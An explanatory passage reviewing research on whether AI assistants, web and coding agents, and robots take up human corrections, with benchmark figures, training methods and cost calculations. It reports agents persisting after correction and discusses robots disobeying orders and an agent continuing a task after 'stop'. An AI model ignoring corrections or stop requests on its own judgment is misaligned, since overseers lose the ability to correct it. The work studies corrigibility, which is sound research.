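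The success rate alone is a poor measure of this program. In the easier version, people nearly always got a cup even though the program was wrong every time, because they did all the correcting themselves. If people also improve with practice, a developer who tests an assistant on experienced users will mistake their skill for the assistant's. A recording could also mislead, because an arm hovering over a cup looks as if it has found the right goal even if the person is pushing against it the whole time.

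In a second experiment, the program's goals were correct, but people still changed how they steered. Twenty-four participants moved a fast, oversensitive ball around a screen to pop bubbles, with w set to 1, 0.5 and 0 in different rounds. The more control the program had, the more bubbles they popped. At w = 0, the keys affected only the program's guess about which bubble the person wanted. Ten participants reported pressing keys more or less at random in that round, and eight reported giving very little input. When participants had full control (w = 1), one reported random pressing and none reported minimal input.

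The best scores therefore came in the round where people's inputs were least informative. Someone who presses keys at random has a β of 0, but the program kept treating those presses as evidence of a goal. If it had started chasing the wrong bubbles, many participants would no longer have been giving it input that could correct it.

Both tasks were short and simple, and most participants were students. People may not manage to work against an assistant in the same way on more complex tasks.

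### Web agents interrupted partway

A person who wants to correct a language-model agent filling in a web form usually has to tell it what to change, because they can't physically push it. *When Users Change Their Mind* tests how agents respond to such messages in 165 tasks on working copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, an online shop, the shop's management system and a map.

For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote altered versions of the request, each with a later message that restores the original task. The later message supplies a missing detail (an addition), corrects a wrong one (a revision), or drops a requirement (a retraction). The researchers checked all of these by hand.

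To decide when to interrupt the agent, the researchers first ran it on the altered request alone and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60 percent of that run, inserted the message and let the agent continue. As a baseline, they used the run without the message and judged it against the final goal, even though the agent never learned of that goal. The table shows success rates calculated from the published counts, with the baseline in brackets.

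| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

The best model still failed in almost half of the tasks. But these models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

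A success doesn't always mean that the agent acted on the message. Opus reached the final goal in 30 percent of the retraction tasks without seeing the message, so the retraction column overstates the message's effect. The researchers had tried to ensure that every message would change the right answer, but in many of these tasks the dropped requirement evidently made no difference, or the agent had ignored it from the start. Every task was run both with and without the message, so a fairer measure is how many of the tasks that Opus failed without the message it solved with it. Opus failed 115 retraction tasks without the message and solved 41 of them (36 percent) with it. For revisions, it failed 161 and solved 86 of them (53 percent).

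The failures are also ambiguous, because no agent got the complete request from the start, so we can't tell how many of these tasks it could have done without interruption. If Opus could solve 60 percent of them uninterrupted, its 54 percent on revisions would mean that interruptions had very little effect. If it could solve 90 percent, it would be failing four in ten of the tasks it was able to do.

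In one pair of runs, the agent had to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. It had already entered downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the new starting point but left the old one in the "From" field and answered from the old route. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the map recalculate the route before answering.

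The failed run is "acknowledged only" under the coding rules in the last section. The web page made the mistake easy because it showed a finished route with plausible times and didn't indicate that the starting point was out of date. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a contrast, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is.

Another result hints that agents may notice a message but fail to act on it. In the addition tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 failed both with and without the message, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens (short pieces of text) after an interruption than in the matching baseline run, but took only about one more action.

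The title of *When Users Change Their Mind* describes revisions, in which the agent has done exactly what the user asked and the user then asks for something else. A revision gives the agent no reason to doubt how it interprets people, whereas the correction of a wrong guess also gives it a reason to question whatever led to the guess. Additions come closer to that kind of correction. If a user asks for travel times without naming a starting point, the agent has to fill one in, and when the user adds "from Randyland", that corrects the agent's assumption.

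The messages were also unusually easy to act on because each one stated plainly what had changed, unlike a broken block or a bare "stop".

A second experiment split the missing information across three messages of mixed types. After all three, Opus solved 41.8 percent of the tasks, compared with 52 to 55 percent when a single message completed the request. Keeping track of several changes may be harder than handling one, but the comparison is rough because the two experiments began with different requests. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell from 21.2 percent after the second message to 20.6 percent after the third. The researchers take this as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, though the drop amounts to only one of the 165 tasks.

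### Why people step in

The interruptions in that benchmark were all scripted, whereas *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* recorded when real people chose to step in. Twenty participants each did ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing with an agent that operated a web browser. They could pause it at any time, carry out some steps themselves and hand control back. On average, people performed 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a set task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in one they had chosen.

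Besides the wrong clicks, loops and unstated preferences described earlier, participants corrected the agent when it overlooked a requirement in the request, such as a $100 limit for a pair of shoes. Some interventions weren't corrections, as when participants took over because the agent couldn't operate a drop-down menu or solve a captcha, the puzzle websites use to block programs.

How an agent should respond after a person takes over depends on why they did. If the person solved a captcha, the agent should carry on as before, but if they replaced the wrong brand of toothpaste in the basket, carrying on as before may put the wrong brand back. These cases can look alike in a log that records only the pause and the person's clicks. A coder who treated every takeover as a correction would count carrying on after a captcha as persistence, even though the agent did the right thing.

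Participants sometimes stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, particularly in tasks they had already repeated because of its mistakes. They had adapted to the agent, much as people adapted to the robot arm. An agent that treated every interruption as evidence against its latest action would learn the wrong thing from these early interruptions.

People also differed in what they did after stepping in. The researchers sorted the 20 participants into four groups by how often, how much and how late they intervened, and by how often they gave control back. "Collaborative" users made short, early interventions and then let the agent continue. "Hands-on" users intervened often and kept trading control with the agent. "Takeover" users stepped in late and tended to finish the task themselves, while "hands-off" users hardly intervened. These groups are a useful description but not a firm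 typology, because the sample was small and the researchers set the number of groups in advance.

The handback rate measures how often users return control to the agent after correcting it. It is the share of interventions after which the agent takes at least one more action. Any action counts, including one that repeats the mistake, so the rate shows how often the agent had a chance to respond, not uptake. Suppose an agent persists after half of all corrections when it gets the chance. It will persist about five times with a user who corrects it ten times and always hands back control, but only about once with a user who corrects it ten times and hands back control twice. The agent would look far more stubborn with the first user, although the second may have stopped trusting it.

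### Coding agents in daily use

The largest set of corrections from outside a laboratory is *SWE-chat*, which held almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user messages by September 2026. Its figures on interruptions and objections cover only Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which accounts for about 69 percent of the sessions. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and objected to its finished work in 45.7 percent. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3 percent of turns.

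These rates barely depended on how much of the code the agent wrote and stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. Models improved a great deal in that time, but users may also have given them harder work. Across all the agents, pushback was most common in two groups of topics, at 74 percent each. One was user interface work, where a person can often see at a glance that something is wrong.

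Yet 87.5 percent of the sessions scored at least 50 out of 100 for success. A language model gave these scores, but when people rated a sample of 100 sessions, 88 scored 50 or above. Sessions average about 13 user messages, so if the Claude Code rate holds for the rest, a typical session includes about six objections and still counts as a success.

Part of the explanation is that the scoring instructions tell the model to give heavy weight to how a session ends, so an agent can recover most of its score if the session ends well. The description of scores from 50 to 69 even allows for a user who had to redirect the agent more than once on the same point. The 87.5 percent can therefore include sessions in which the agent repeatedly persisted after being corrected.

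The pushback rate doesn't measure how often agents persist after a correction, because its labels cover only the user's messages. An agent that followed every correction immediately would still get plenty of pushback if it kept making new mistakes. The label "correction" also covers users who change their requirements, as in "on second thought, skip the tests", though most objections probably come from users who still want what they wanted at the start. When a language model labeled each session with its dominant type of user, people who changed the overall goal accounted for 4.6 percent of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8.0 percent of the others.

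Labelling errors affect this estimate less than they would for a rare event. If the model mislabelled 21 percent of messages in each direction, as in the earlier example, a measured rate of 45.7 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 43 percent.

*SWE-chat* includes at least one clear case of persistence. In a session that scored 10 out of 100, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections, and never checked whether that setting controlled what the user was complaining about. The agent was wrong about how the program worked but may well have understood the goal, so further explanations of what the animation should look like wouldn't necessarily have helped. Persistence in coding sessions can come from a wrong belief about the code as well as from a wrong guess about what the user wants, and a count of repeated corrections wouldn't separate the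 two.

Users often step in before there is anything to undo. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent calls a specific command to start work once its plan is finished. This command makes up only 0.1 percent of the agents' tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7 percent of interruptions. Correcting a plan at this stage also makes persistence easier to spot, because if the agent carries out the old plan anyway, there is a written record of what it was told to drop.

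Other corrections never reach the agent. In the sessions that the researchers could match to particular code changes, users left about 30 percent of the agent's lines out of the final version they saved. Some of those lines may have been harmless leftovers. But when a user deletes unwanted code without telling the agent, the agent has no correction to respond to, so if it writes the same code again in the next session, it isn't persisting by the definition used here.

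The people in this collection aren't typical of coding agent users. They work on public projects, installed a new tool that records their sessions, and agreed to share the results. About 16 percent of the sessions come from the company that makes the tool. Experienced early adopters may correct an agent more precisely than other users and notice sooner when it hasn't followed a correction.

The collection also leaves out the sessions in which persistence may have done the most damage. The tool stores a session together with the code that the user saves, so someone who gives up and discards all the code usually leaves no record. The average success score in the recorded sessions is 73.2. The researchers calculated that if users had abandoned 10 percent of all sessions, and each of those scored zero, the average would be 65.9. At 30 percent, it would be 51.2.

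## How can assistants be made to take up corrections, and when should they not?

The people who steered the misdirected robot arm had to learn to work around it. Developers can instead change the assistant's training episodes, the simulated people in those episodes, the questions it asks before acting, or the quantity it maximises. They can also change how it interprets a correction, using pragmatic inference or the confidence estimate for physical pushes. An assistant that takes up corrections more readily will also take up more mistaken ones, so developers have to weigh the risk of following mistaken corrections against the risk of ignoring valid ones.

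### Putting corrections into the training episodes

If an assistant never encounters corrections in training, the obvious remedy is to add some. Röder and Eppe did this with a simulated arm that learned from an instructor program. They added each correction to the end of the original instruction, and the arm acted on the combined text. The arm needed the original instruction because a correction such as "actually, the green" names neither the task nor the shape. It lost one point for each step until it had done what the instructor wanted, so it lost more points if it ignored the correction.

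When only two objects are on the table, the arm can learn to respond correctly without understanding the correction, by switching to the other object whenever the text gets longer, but with three it has to use the words. Röder and Eppe left out the tasks that were too hard for their method and ran each remaining experiment only three times.

Their instructor is also unusually reliable because it detects mistakes with the same function that calculates the reward. It doesn't object when the arm is handling the right item, so an arm trained this way gets no practice with mistaken objections. The arm may also come to treat silence as approval, as in the wall example with the nearly perfect corrector.

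Adding a correction to the instruction can make a robot perform worse if it has never trained on such text. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) simulated a fault that pulled a robot's hand off course, in a different direction in each episode. The robot's controller succeeded in 42 percent of episodes without help. When the researchers added corrections such as "push right, slightly" to its instruction, success fell to 16 percent.

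They then trained the controller to use these corrections, which came from a language model that monitored the robot. In about half of the training examples, they replaced the correction with one for a different fault and changed the target movement to match. The same scene could then appear with different corrections and target movements, so the controller had to use the correction to find the right movement. The success rate rose to 84 percent. This method prevents the kind of shortcut that is possible when there are two objects on a table.

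Correcting the goal partway through a task was harder. A controller learns each task from familiar starting positions, so it has little training in starting on the milk with the butter already in its hand. When Zhang and colleagues gave a trained controller the corrected task after three short sequences of movement, it completed the task in 7 percent of episodes. The controller had the right instruction but could not carry it out from where it was, which a coder could mistake for a failure to register the correction.

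RoboThink therefore has the robot retrace its own movements, with the gripper open, before it starts the new task. With this step, it completed 91 to 100 percent of misheard and changed requests. The step needs no extra training, but it helps only if reversing the movements restores a usable situation. It would not help after the robot had spilled milk, for example. All of these tests were in simulation.

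A developer also has to decide how long a correction should last. In *Hi Robot* (2025), when a person interrupts by speaking, the robot's planner immediately chooses a new command. After the robot has obeyed an interruption such as "leave it alone", the person can signal that it may return to the earlier command. This lets the robot distinguish a permitted return from a relapse, but it requires the person to say one more thing.

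*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a system that keeps corrections beyond the current task. A language model writes programs for a robot arm, a person corrects the results in words, and the system stores what it learns in a library of skills. As the library grew, the robot needed less human intervention on new tasks. Storing corrections could keep an assistant from returning to its old behavior in the next session, but it could also turn a one-off request into a lasting rule. For example, someone who rejects a brand of toothpaste today because it is too expensive may want it next month.

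### Simulated users and credit for single turns

For language-model assistants, the corrections have to come from a simulated user, who must make the right ones. *PersonaForge* (2026) analysed records of people working with agents and found that users explicitly signalled an error in 38.7 percent of sessions with more than one user message. About 7,000 of the corrections concerned lost context, 2,100 a wrong approach and 1,900 the format. Another 714 concerned an ignored instruction, the category closest to persistence. These counts come from a list of typical phrases, so they miss corrections in unusual wording. Still, they suggest that a simulated user should often remind the agent of something it has already been told.

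Simulated users trained on real conversations may be better than prompted ones at teaching assistants to take up corrections. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trained models to play users and to estimate how the user privately judged each reply. Assistants trained with these simulators, using the estimated judgments as a reward, did better overall than assistants trained with prompted simulators, though this doesn't necessarily mean they took up corrections better.

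Training with more difficult users may not be enough either. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on customer-service and booking tasks. They hid randomly chosen sentences of the simulated user's replies from the agent, while the user went on as if the agent had received everything. When 40 percent of sentences were hidden, having trained with the same share hidden did not help the larger model. In the customer-service tasks, it succeeded 41.2 percent of the time after training with complete replies and 39.2 percent after training with incomplete ones. In the booking tasks, the figures were 74.6 and 74.8 percent.

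One possible reason is how training assigns credit. The standard method that Bao and colleagues used compares whole conversations and gives every turn in a successful one the same credit, so a turn that asks for a missing date gets as much as one that repeats a failed search. Likewise, if an agent books the wrong flight again after the user objects but eventually books the right one, training would reward the repeated mistake too.

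In their alternative, the agent writes down before each action what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. The method then finds turns from different conversations that had reached the same situation and compares what followed. The value of a turn is the final reward multiplied by 0.95 once for each remaining turn.

In an invented example, three conversations reach the point where the user rejects a booking. In two of them, the agent changes course and succeeds four turns later, so its response is worth 0.95⁴, or 0.81. In the third, it repeats the booking and succeeds only after ten turns, so its response is worth 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. The average is 0.74, so changing course gains credit and repeating the booking loses it, even though all three conversations succeed. The method can match these turns only if the agent's notes record the rejected booking.

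In the booking tasks with 40 percent of sentences hidden, the smaller model reached 76.8 percent with the new method and 72.0 percent with the standard one. The larger model reached 81.5 and 74.8 percent. Three runs of one configuration differed by up to 6.1 points, so the smaller model's gain could be chance. The new method also began with a short supervised training phase that the standard one lacked. That phase alone doesn't explain the gain, because another method that started from it scored only 57.9 and 59.1 percent.

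Bao and colleagues studied lost information, so their work doesn't show whether the same method would improve uptake of corrections. A developer could test this with the replay procedure in *When Users Change Their Mind* by giving an agent the same corrections before and after training.

### Asking before acting

An assistant that asks a good question first may not need correcting. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* defines the value of a question a, after a conversation h, as

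V(a | h) = E[ maxᵧ E[ U(y) | h, a, o ] ] − maxᵧ E[ U(y) | h ].

Here o is the user's answer, y is what the assistant might produce and U(y) is its value to the user. The first term is the expected value of the assistant's best output once it has the answer, and the second is the expected value of its best output without the answer. Suppose a right guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the assistant is 60 percent sure how high the walls should be, a reliable answer is worth 0.4. If it is 95 percent sure about the roof, a reliable answer is worth only 0.05. It should ask about the walls first, and about the roof only if the burden on the user of being asked is less than 0.05.

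The training used detailed descriptions of photographs. A program removed up to 15 details from each description and turned the rest into a short request. The assistant could question a simulated user who knew the full description, and its reward was the share of the missing details that its final description restored. With one question for each missing detail, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7 percent of them and the trained one 78.2 percent. Without questions, neither recovered more than 15 percent.

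The researchers trained a second version of the assistant with impatient users, who could stop answering at any point. This had no clear benefit. In tests with impatient users, it recovered 65.9 percent of the details, compared with 69.1 percent for the assistant trained with patient users. The researchers therefore used the assistant trained with patient users in their study with people.

In that study, 76 participants each tried to reproduce six photographs by writing a request and answering questions for as long as they liked. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per photograph with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one. With the trained assistant, they also finished in 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9, although they had more words to read and write. Their answers brought the generated image closer to the photograph by 0.016 on the similarity measure with the trained assistant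 and by 0.009 with the untrained one. The trained assistant had no significant advantage when people answered one question or none.

Bao and colleagues had less success with a simple prompt. When they told an agent that the customer's reply might be incomplete, it asked five times as often after losing part of a reply, but its success rate changed by less than two points. In their replays, a single request at the right point recovered far more than asking whenever something was missing, so choosing the right question apparently helps more than asking more often.

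These questions prevent wrong guesses but don't show what an assistant does after a correction. The participants could look at the target throughout and received an image only at the end of each round, so they had no work in progress to correct. The same training might produce good questions after a correction, such as "only this block, or the whole row?", but nobody has tested that.

### Helping without inferring a goal

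Persistence in an assistance game comes from pursuing a wrong goal hypothesis, so another remedy is to do without one. The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* maximises the person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's present action affects the future. Let s be the current state, aᴴ the person's action and s⁺ a state some random number of steps later. The measure is the mutual information

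I(aᴴ; s⁺ | s) = E[ log₂ ( P(s⁺ | s, aᴴ) / P(s⁺ | s) ) ].

If the future looks the same whatever the person does, the ratio is always 1 and the measure is zero. If the person is equally likely to take either of two actions, and each leads to a different future, the measure is one bit. The assistant maximises the discounted sum of these values over the episode. To estimate them, it trains one network to predict the future given the person's action and another to predict it without the action, then takes the difference.

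This objective gives the assistant a reason to respect an undo action. Suppose the person is equally likely to break a block in a wall or leave it. If the assistant accepts the break, the person's choice determines whether the block is there later, and the objective's value is one bit. If the assistant always puts the block back, the choice has no effect and the value is zero. The assistant can compare these values without knowing how high the wall should be.

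The reason to accept corrections is much weaker when they are rare, because the measure uses the actions people actually take. Accepting the break is worth only 0.08 bits on average for someone who breaks the block 1 percent of the time, and nothing for a silent training partner, who never breaks it.

An assistant that has no hypothesis about a person's goal can also persist in a course the person rejects. People sometimes want fewer options. The paper's example is a couple who choose to have a child even though it limits where they can go on holiday. In an invented example, a person has one chance to lock a door and does so half the time. An open door adds 0.3 bits to every later step, and each step's delay reduces that value by 10 percent, so an open door adds 2.7 bits in total. If the assistant leaves the door as the person left it, the choice is worth one bit and the open door adds 2.7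 half the time, for an average of 2.35. If the assistant always reopens the door, the choice is worth nothing, but the open door always adds 2.7. The assistant therefore does better by unlocking the door the person has just locked.

The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward for the person. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over everything they could want, and that every state is reachable. Because the guarantee covers only an average over goals, it doesn't protect a person with one particular goal, such as keeping the door locked.

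In one Overcooked kitchen, the empowerment-based assistant waited for a simulated cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. In another, more cramped kitchen, it scored 91 points with the cook, compared with 69 for an assistant that moved at random and 39 for one that inferred the cook's reward. But the reward-inferring assistant did worse than random movement in two of the three kitchens, so beating it doesn't show that empowerment is better than a well-built goal predictor such as the one in AssistanceZero.

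Another limit is that an assistant may account only for its user's control. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a simulated bystander into small grid worlds where an assistant moved boxes for a user. The assistant trained to increase the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27 to 96 percent of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. If a bystander pushed a box back, this assistant's objective would give no weight to the objection.

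### When disobeying helps the person

The remedies so far assume that the person is right. Milli and colleagues measured what a robot can gain by sometimes disobeying, which they call the autonomy advantage:

Δ = E[ R(robot's action) − R(ordered action) ].

A robot that follows every order has a Δ of zero. Suppose that in each round one of two actions is worth 1 and the other 0, and that the person orders the better one 80 percent of the time. An obedient robot earns 0.8 per round on average. A robot that has learned the person's goal always chooses the better action, so it earns 1 per round and has a Δ of 0.2. It disobeys the 20 percent of orders that call for the worse action.

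They proved that the reward-maximising robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one in every round, and that it gains an advantage whenever the person is less than perfectly rational. When the person errs more often, the robot can eventually gain more, but it takes longer to learn the goal because each order is weaker evidence of that goal.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Each round is independent of the last, so disobedience can't cause lasting damage. The reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can observe, and the robot has the right prior over the weights and the right model of how the person errs.

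If the robot lacks some of the features the person cares about, Δ can be negative. If the robot in the example chose the better action only 70 percent of the time because of a missing feature, its Δ would be −0.1, and the person would be better off with an obedient robot. The trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed helped in simulation. With a trial of ten orders, robots earned more than robots that never checked their model when features were missing, and as much when none were. (Carey's trial-period example, discussed earlier, shows how a wrong model can pass such a check.)

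A wrong estimate of the person's rationality does less harm to a robot that ignores its prior and adopts the goal that best explains the person's orders. The estimate multiplies all of this robot's weights by the same factor, so its ranking of the actions stays the same. A wrong estimate can mislead the reward-maximising robot, because that robot weighs the orders against its prior.

### Inputs the person did not intend

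Some signals are mistaken because the person's hand slipped or the device misread the input. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) studied people controlling a simulated robot by sipping and puffing on a straw. Soft and hard breaths mean different things, and the robot can move along only one dimension at a time, so the user must also use the straw to switch dimensions.

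The system separates the robot action the user wanted (a), the breath the user meant to make (i) and the breath the sensor measured (m). Bayes' rule then gives

P(a | m) ∝ P(a) · Σᵢ P(m | i) · P(i | a).

The probabilities in the sum came from two short tests with each participant. One recorded how often they chose the right breath for an action, and the other recorded how often the sensor measured the breath they were asked to make.

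In an invented example, a soft puff moves the robot and a hard puff switches the dimension it moves in. The user always knows which puff to make, but the sensor measures 20 percent of their soft puffs as hard, along with 90 percent of their hard puffs. On a straight stretch, where the system puts the probability that the user wants to keep moving at 99 percent, a measured hard puff raises the probability of an intended switch only from 1 to 4 percent, so the system treats it as a slip. At a corner, where the probability of an intended switch is already 90 percent, the same measurement raises it to 98 percent.

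Ten participants completed 360 trials, divided equally among no assistance, a version of the system that blocked apparent slips, and a version that replaced them with the action the user probably wanted. Both versions intervened only when the system's confidence was high. Replacing apparent slips gave the shortest trials, the most successes and a significantly lower workload.

Trials were longest when the system blocked inputs, longer even than with no assistance. Two switches in one direction have the same effect as one in the other, so a user without assistance could reach the right dimension by the longer route. The blocking version allowed only the shortest route, so some of the inputs it blocked may have been deliberate steps in a workable plan that the system kept blocking.

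The system could override people successfully because it knew the path they were supposed to follow. An assistant that has to guess the goal can't tell slips from real corrections as easily, because both depart from its guess. Gopinath and colleagues also note that the replacement version saves people the work of fixing slips without their noticing. When the system is wrong, though, the person may not realise that it has overridden them.

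### Comparing the two errors

Let q be the probability that the person meant the correction. Let Cᵢ be the cost of ignoring a real correction and Cₒ the cost of obeying a mistaken one. Ignoring the correction then costs q · Cᵢ on average and obeying it costs (1 − q) · Cₒ, so obeying is cheaper when

q > Cₒ / (Cᵢ + Cₒ).

In the earlier group of 10,000 people, 1,200 broke a block once and 300 of them meant it, so q was 0.25. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the assistant should carry on. If ignoring a real correction is four times as bad as obeying a mistaken one, the threshold is 0.2 and the assistant should give way at the first broken block. "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al.) makes a similar comparison for shutdown.

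The table uses invented penalties for a language-model agent that can also ask the person questions. In every row, q is 0.8, and asking has a penalty of 0.5 and gets a reliable answer.

| Correction | Cᵢ | Cₒ | Ignore | Obey | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" while the agent drafts a paragraph | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | obey |
| "Stop" before it emails all customers | 100 | 1 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.5 | obey |
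| "No, delete the old folder too" | 2 | 100 | 1.6 | 20 | 0.5 | ask |
| "Stop" halfway through moving a database | 10 | 100 | 8 | 20 | 0.5 | ask |

The person is equally likely to mean the correction in all four rows, so the answers differ because of what the agent could undo afterwards. If it stops drafting by mistake, it can start again, but it can't take back an email or restore a permanently deleted folder. If the agent moved the folder to a recycle bin instead, the loss from obeying a mistaken request would fall from 100 to perhaps 1. The average loss from obeying would then be 0.2, and the agent wouldn't need to ask.

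Whether the agent should ask also depends on how often people answer correctly. Suppose they answer wrongly 10 percent of the time, perhaps because they click "yes" without reading the question. In 2 percent of all cases, the agent then deletes a folder the person wanted to keep, which adds 2 to the average loss. In another 8 percent, it keeps a folder the person wanted gone, which adds 0.16. The average loss from asking is now 2.66, compared with 1.6 for leaving the folder alone.

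In the database example, carrying on is the better choice if nobody is there to answer, since its expected loss is 8, compared with 20 for stopping. An agent may continue in this case, provided it states its reason. If the person says "stop" again and q rises to 0.95, the expected loss is 9.5 for carrying on and 5 for stopping, so the agent should stop.

These calculations use the agent's own estimate of q, which can be wrong in the same way as its guess about the goal. Suppose it puts q at 0.25 when the true figure is 0.8. It would ignore the request to stop drafting, because the threshold for drafting is one in three. It would still hold back the email, because sending would be the better choice only if the agent were more than 99 percent sure that the person didn't mean "stop". A fixed rule to halt before any irreversible step when told to stop would therefore do little harm where halting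 is safe, and it would work even when the agent's model of the person is badly wrong.
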